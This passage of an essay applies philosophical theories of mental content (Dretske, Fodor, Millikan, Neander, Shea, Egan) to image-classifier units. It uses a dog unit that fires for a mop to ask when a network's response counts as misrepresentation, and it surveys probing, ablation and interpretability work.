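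Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second label. It defeats the theory that a state represents whatever causes it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the crude causal theory. In the encyclopedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If foxes can cause this kind of belief, the theory gives it the content *cat or small fox*, and Joan's belief is true. By the same reasoning, every other apparent error also counts as true. Philosophers often regard a capacity for error as essential to representation, so they have looked for theories that allow it.

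The classic case is the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter moves past it. The frog's visual state might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. The pellet makes the state mistaken on the first two readings but correct on the third, and the frog behaves the same way on all three.

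Two invented versions of the dog unit make the theories easier to compare. Let h be the strength of dog-head features in a picture, s the strength of shaggy strands, and m the strength of a pattern that only mops have. In the training photographs, dogs have h = s = 1, everything else has h = s = 0, and m is always 0. The mop has h = 0 and s = m = 1.

- The strand unit returns max(0, 3s).
- The head unit returns max(0, 3h + 3m).

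Both return 3 for dogs and the mop and 0 for everything else in the training set, but they respond to the mop for different reasons.

### What causes the response, and what would have caused it

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske based content on information. In his strict sense, a unit's firing indicates a dog only if there is a dog and, given certain background conditions, the probability of a dog when the unit fires is 1. If even one mop makes the unit fire, the probability is below 1, unless the absence of mops counts as a background condition. A unit also can't indicate a dog by mistake, because if it fires when there is no dog, it doesn't indicate a dog.

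Dretske tried to account for error by saying that meaning is fixed during a learning period. If firing indicated dogs during learning, a later response to a mop is a mistake. This seems to suit trained networks. Jerry Fodor, who named the disjunction problem, objected that a mop would also have made the unit fire during learning had one appeared then, so the firing never indicated dogs alone. The objection is less decisive for a network, because a mop in the training set would also have changed the weights, and the trained unit might then have ignored mops.

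In 1986 Dretske proposed instead that a representation has the *function* of indicating something, which it can fail to do. He saw a problem in certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny magnets steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. For the dog unit, the corresponding choice is between dogs and the patterns of pixels that dogs produce.

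Dretske argued that a system has determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of patterns could be the content. A classifier whose weights no longer change can't do this, so by this standard its units would have no determinate content. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement.

Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, doesn't use history. If a unit fires for both dogs and mops, the theory counts the mop response as a mistake when it depends on the dog response but the dog response doesn't depend on it. This means that if the unit didn't respond to dogs, it wouldn't respond to mops either, but it would still respond to dogs if it didn't respond to mops.

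We can check this in a network by editing its weights. The strand unit has one relevant weight, so any change to it that stops the unit responding to dogs also stops it responding to mops, and vice versa. This symmetrical dependence suggests that the unit's content is *shaggy strands*. The head unit has a separate weight for each response, so neither response depends on the other, and the theory gives no reason to call the mop response a mistake.

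The theory also needs to specify which changes count. For example, a third unit returns max(0, 3h + 2s − 1), which is 4 for a dog and 1 for a mop. To silence it for dogs with the smallest change to its two weights (by the sum of squares), we lower them to 1 and 0, which also silences it for mops. To silence it for mops, we need only lower the second weight to 1, and the unit still returns 3 for dogs. By this test, the mop response is a mistake. But if we instead silence the unit for dogs by changing only the first weight, to −1, it still returns 1 for mops, so whether the mop response is a mistake depends on how we choose to edit the unit.

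### What the response is for

Dretske's 1986 proposal belongs to a family of theories called teleosemantics, which base content on functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, because animals have hearts now as a result of pumping blood having helped earlier animals survive. A heart that stops still has this function. Similarly, a state in an animal or network can have the function of representing dogs and fail to perform it by responding to a mop.

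Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading proponents, disagree about the frog. Millikan looks at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors survive when the state coincided with food, so on her view the content is *frog food* and the state is wrong about the pellet. Neander looks at what evolution selected the visual system to respond to. That can't be nutritional value, because a frog's eyes can't detect it. On her view, the content is something like *small, dark, moving thing*, and the state is correct about the pellet.

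Millikan's and Neander's theories also disagree about the mop. Later layers use the dog unit's activation to raise the scores of dog breeds, which reduced training errors when the photograph showed a dog. On Millikan's theory, the strand unit and the head unit therefore both represent dogs, and both misrepresent the mop. On Neander's theory, the strand unit represents shaggy strands and represents the mop correctly, while the head unit represents heads and misrepresents it.

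Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's view with a story about creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made it useful. Yet a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it, and if somebody planted a red flag among the snorf, it would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this result and distinguishes the property that causes a state from the property it represents.

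Some real units in image classifiers are in a similar position. When Augustin and colleagues edited photographs to increase the activation of a unit associated with fiddler crabs, the background became sandier. The class score for fiddler crabs relied on the unit, so it arguably means *fiddler crab* on Millikan's theory, but it means *sand* on Neander's. *Sand* better predicts the unit's response to an empty beach, while *fiddler crab* better explains why training connected the unit to the fiddler crab class.

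Neander also objected that Millikan's contents are too specific. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so on her theory the content should be *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. Millikan replied that the frog's visual system would have to be sensitive to signs of infection for the state to have that content. This makes content depend more on what the producing system can detect, which brings her closer to Neander.

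Neander's theory has the opposite problem, because it seems to leave little room for error. She replies that a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, and that these responses do misrepresent. The theory would still count many of a classifier's surprising responses as correct. If training made a unit respond to shaggy strands, its responses to a mop, a wig and a fringed rug would all be correct.

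### Explaining success, and content as a gloss

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines functions with correlations. A system has a task function if it reliably produces some outcome from a range of inputs and conditions, and if a process such as natural selection or learning with feedback has stabilised that outcome. Classifying photographs correctly would be such a task. A unit carries information about dogs that the network can exploit if, throughout some region and for a single underlying reason,

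P(dog | the unit fires) > P(dog)

(or the probability is lower throughout the region). The unit's content depends on which of these correlations explains how the network performs its task.

This explanation depends on the region where training stabilised the outcome. Suppose a catalogue of cleaning equipment has 1,000 pictures, of which 200 show mops and one shows a dog, and the unit fires for all 201. The probability of a dog when the unit fires is only about 0.5%. This doesn't count against the label *dog*, because the network didn't learn from the catalogue. The mop response is probably a mistake on Shea's account, since the unit's correlation with dogs helps explain the network's success on its training labels.

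But the unit's correlations with heads and strands also help to explain it, so we still need a reason to think *dog* is the better explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Shea's account may inherit the problem of overly specific contents from Millikan's. Other critics think his conditions for having any content are too weak. For example, a plant that closes its flowers in response to either temperature or light counts as minimally robust.

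Frances Egan doubts that there is a fact about whether an unexpected response is a mistake. On her view, the scientific account of such a system is the mathematical function it computes, and content is a gloss that a researcher adds to connect the mathematics with the task. Someone explaining why the classifier does well on photographs might gloss the strand unit as *dog*, which would make its response to a mop a mistake. Someone explaining why the classifier labels a mop as a poodle might instead gloss the unit as *shaggy strands*, and the same response would then not be a mistake.

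Egan's view fits the way many researchers use labels, as convenient summaries. A drawback is that if the purpose of an explanation determines the content, two people with different purposes don't disagree when one labels a unit *dog* and the other labels it *strands*. Evidence about the unit can then show only that a label is unhelpful, not that it is wrong. Shea, by contrast, argues that content helps explain a system's success, but Egan has questioned how useful such explanations are.

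### Training in place of evolution

In a trained network, gradient descent plays the part of natural selection. It changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the training error L. For the head unit's weight on the mop pattern, w_m, the size of the step depends on

∂L/∂w_m = (∂L/∂y) × (∂y/∂w_m) = (∂L/∂y) × m

when the unit is firing, and it is zero when the unit is silent. In every training photograph m is 0, so the gradient is always zero and w_m keeps its random starting value. (Many programs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights and would slowly reduce this one.) The unit's weight on heads, by contrast, has its value because responding to dogs reduced the error. In the strand unit, the weight that training raised for dogs is also the one that produces the mop response.

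If a unit's training history determines its content, pictures absent from training can't help determine that content, because they had no effect on the weights. But the content can still apply to them. Shea gives the example of someone who learns from a few trees that the number of rings matches the tree's age. This person may never have seen a tree with 42 rings, but their belief that such a tree is 42 years old is correct for the same reason as their earlier beliefs. Similarly, a unit that learned to detect dogs' heads can correctly represent a breed that never appeared in training.

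A unit can also respond correctly to an absent picture by accident. In another of Shea's examples, someone learns that a certain green on meat is a sign of bacteria, and so avoids leaves of the same green, which happen to contain an unrelated toxin. Similarly, the head unit would be right by accident if it fired through w_m for a komondor, a dog whose corded coat looks like a mop and can hide its face.

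The training objective doesn't define a correct response to the mop either. Freiesleben (2023) points out in a footnote to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the best possible predictor has fixed values only where the data have positive probability. A predictor could therefore give any output for the mop and still be the best possible one on a distribution without mops.

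Training may also reward something other than the label a researcher has in mind. A classifier is trained to match the labels people attached to pictures, so the unit's content might be *picture that people label as a dog*. This makes no difference for the mop. But if annotators labelled many wolves as huskies, firing for a wolf would be a mistake if the content is *dog* and correct if it is *picture that people label as a dog*.

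Philosophers have made similar proposals about language models. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a Millikan-style theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network, and concludes that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that the features of language models initially represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in text and annotations.

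The usual historical theories imply that the number and face units in untrained networks have no content. They also imply that Swampman, an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson formed by chance, has no beliefs because he has no history. Many people find this hard to accept. On these theories, the units of a network whose random starting weights happened to match a trained network's would also lack content. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things whose structure merely looks optimised. If looking optimised is enough for a function, the response of this network's dog unit to a mop could still be a mistake.

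### An odd response as evidence

The question about the mop conflates two claims. One is that the response partly constitutes the unit's content, so a unit that responded differently to mops would, for that reason, represent something different. The other is that the response is only evidence of which property training rewarded the unit for responding to.

If a unit's responses alone determine its content, the strand unit and the head unit have the same content for dogs and mops. If training determines content, they may differ, and the mop response is some evidence for strands, because a leftover weight would rarely be large enough to produce as strong a response as a dog does. More pictures could settle the question. A photograph of a shaved dog (h = 1, s = 0) gives 0 for the strand unit and 3 for the head unit, and a shaggy wig gives the reverse.

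Heads and strands always occur together in the training photographs, so a response to either would have reduced the error equally. This makes it unclear which property training rewarded. Fodor used a similar case against teleosemantics. If all the flies in a frog's pond are small, dark, moving things, and nothing else there is, then snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Neander can answer that selection works only on sensitivities a system has, so training rewarded the strand unit for its response to strands, because it had no response to heads. Unusual pictures are therefore informative even if the unit's responses to them are no part of what it means, since they can reveal a sensitivity that was already there during training.

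The two claims also differ over responses that look like side effects of the network's arithmetic. If every response is part of the unit's content, the label has to cover any patch of noise that excites the unit, and it becomes an endless list that no response could contradict. On the evidential claim, responses are only evidence of content, so a researcher can discount the noise after tracing the response to a weight that training hardly affected. I think this favours the evidential claim as an account of labels like *dog*. Someone who only wants to predict when the unit fires still has to account for the mop and the noise, whatever the unit represents.

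### Testing for information, use and misrepresentation

Most of these theories agree on some conditions for representation, which can be tested without choosing between the theories. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three: a pattern of activations h represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, the system uses this information to perform its task, and an activation can misrepresent Z. Her examples are all language models, but she intends the conditions to apply to neural networks more widely.

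To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to read Z from the activations. The information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The probe's average error (its cross-entropy) can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a successful probe guarantees a minimum of information. For example, if half of the pictures show dogs, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about dogs.

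The test for use changes the activations so that probes for Z become less certain, while the outputs of probes for other properties barely change. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99% and "are" at 1%. If the researcher removes information about singular and plural, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but it wouldn't show that the model had used the information about number.

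To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations so that probes decode the *true* value of property Z, while leaving other properties unchanged. If the output improves as expected, the original activations misrepresented Z. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, changing the activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should raise the probability of "grammatical".

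This test can't be applied to the mop as it stands, because the network has no class for mops, so there is no correct output to move towards. A bearskin, the tall fur hat that some soldiers wear, would work better because ImageNet has a class for it. Suppose the network classifies a bearskin as a poodle. The researcher would change the activations until probes no longer detect *dog*, while keeping the outputs of the fur probes unchanged, and see whether the class changes to "bearskin".

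Keeping fur unchanged may be impossible if the unit carries information about dogs only by responding to fur. Harding says that when two properties are correlated in training and nobody can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. Some philosophers accept the same conclusion about the frog. One of them, Bergman, compares this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and argues that it needn't extend to human beliefs.

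She also explains why it isn't enough to run a simpler test, replacing the bearskin's activations with those from a photograph without a dog. The researcher would have to assume that the network represents the second photograph correctly, which is the kind of thing the test is meant to establish.

### What the network loses without a unit

Ablation, or removing units, is a cruder way to test whether a network uses them. In a 2020 follow-up to Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues studied a layer of 512 units in a network trained to recognise scenes. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class. For ski resorts, the most important units included detectors of snow and mountains. Removing the top 20 reduced accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes to 53.5%, down from 81.4% (guessing gives 50%). Accuracy over all classes fell only from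 53.3% to 52.6%. When they removed the other 492 units instead, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

This is good evidence that the network uses these 20 units to recognise ski resorts. It is weaker evidence that the network uses them as information about snow, because setting a unit to zero removes everything the unit carries, whereas Harding's test requires other properties to stay the same. The evidence for this second claim would be stronger if removing the snow unit also harmed recognition of other snowy scenes but had little effect on recognition of beaches and kitchens.

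Freiesleben draws a less favourable conclusion from an earlier experiment of this kind. Removing units had little effect on overall performance and reduced performance on individual classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. In one network, up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane", and he expects removing all of them would make only a small difference to how well the network recognises airplanes. The ski-resort result suggests he may be underestimating the effect of removing a group, although it comes from different units and a different class. Both results are consistent with information about a class being spread over a few dozen units, so that removing one does limited damage.

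### Wrong by whose standard?

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue by Wentworth and Petersen, describes a practical version of the philosophical problem. Researchers who study trained networks mostly look for correlations, such as a direction in activation space that is active if and only if a picture contains a horse. Suppose a network has a direction that represents horses, but a cow at night sometimes activates it by mistake. A researcher relying only on correlations would conclude that the direction represents horses and some cows, or would call it polysemantic, and would have no way to tell that the network had made a mistake.

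They suggest looking at what training optimised the direction to do as well as what it does, though Wentworth doesn't claim that this is necessarily the right solution. The strand and head units support their argument. Both units respond identically to dogs, mops and the rest of the training set, yet the mop response may be a mistake in one and not in the other. The argument applies only to methods that rely on correlations alone. Someone who also traces the response through the weights, or compares the weights before and after training, can tell the units apart.

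One commenter on the dialogue replied that selection history isn't needed, because activating a horse neuron for a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions. An observer who confidently expects to see a horse when somebody turns on the light, but sees a cow, was wrong. If the observer instead thought brown fur and black and white patches were equally likely, *horse or cow at night* may accurately describe what the neuron means.

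This reply makes the mop question testable. The dog unit's activation is a mistake if it leads later layers to predict "poodle", but not if they combine it with other units and rule out a dog. However, a wrong prediction may not come from an error in the unit itself. The honeycomb unit that led a classifier to the wrong answer about a soccer ball may have correctly detected packed cells, with the error arising in the weights that followed. A wrong prediction shows that an error occurred somewhere between the picture and the output, but further tests are needed to locate it.

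Other commenters objected to the appeal to history. One argued that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against responding to one, so it is hard to see how the response could be a malfunction. This commenter suggested looking at future selection and counting the response as a malfunction if it would be corrected later. For the dog unit, one could add labelled mops to the training set, continue training and see whether the response disappears. But the result might depend on the rest of the network, because training could leave the unit unchanged and teach later layers to compensate.

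Another commenter asked whether training puts pressure on single components at all. A network could recognise objects perfectly using units for odd combinations, such as *horse or night cow or submarine*, if it had enough of them, suitably arranged. Gradient descent adjusts every weight separately, in a way that natural selection can't adjust single genes. But each adjustment depends on the whole network's error, so a unit can keep a strange response indefinitely if other units cancel its effects.

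An unexpected response may reflect misrepresentation by the network or mismeasurement by the method used to find the feature. If a "cat" feature from a sparse autoencoder fires for a raccoon, we can't tell from that response alone whether the network mistook the raccoon for a cat or the autoencoder found a slightly wrong direction.

### Doubts about units and human concepts

Freiesleben questions whether single units represent human concepts at all. For a unit to represent a concept, he requires that it be active when the concept applies, and that removing or altering the unit remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He considers the evidence for single units weak on both conditions. Even the best examples in Network Dissection overlap with the annotated regions by only about 30%, and most units in its most interpretable network don't reach the 4% overlap threshold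 for any concept. The low overlap is partly a product of the method, but that isn't evidence that the units meet the second condition.

He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that controls how selective units are for particular classes. Discouraging selectivity could improve a network's performance, and encouraging it made performance worse. A network therefore doesn't need class-selective units to classify well. This removes one reason to expect such units, though it doesn't show that networks lack them or don't use them. If the information about dogs is spread over many units, one unit's response to a mop can't be judged correct or mistaken on its own.

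Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people don't. He mainly doubts that single units store them. Tim Räz is more optimistic. According to Freiesleben, Räz thinks the existing methods provide compelling evidence that units represent concepts, but calls for additional methods and for using several together.

To test with concept activation vectors, researchers collect pictures that show a concept and pictures that don't, then find the direction in a layer's activation space that best separates them. Räz worries that this direction may not represent the intended concept. If the concept is *basketball* and the basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures, the direction may represent *orange*. Similarly, if researchers find a direction for dogs using photographs of shaggy breeds, a mop might also produce a strong response along it.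 That response would be the researchers' mistake, because the label never matched what the pictures had in common.

Florian Boge goes further and argues that networks don't learn concepts at all. They develop what he calls functional concept proxies, which work like concepts for drawing certain conclusions in certain contexts, but don't capture a concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. Among photographs, the dog unit works much like the concept *dog*, since its activation leads to conclusions about breeds. It has no connection to barking, to puppies or to the fact that mops are not alive. If Boge is right, *dog* and *dog or mop* are both human descriptions of the unit, and neither matches it. The network's output "poodle" is still false, because the mop isn't a poodle, but that is no reason to call the unit's activation false too.
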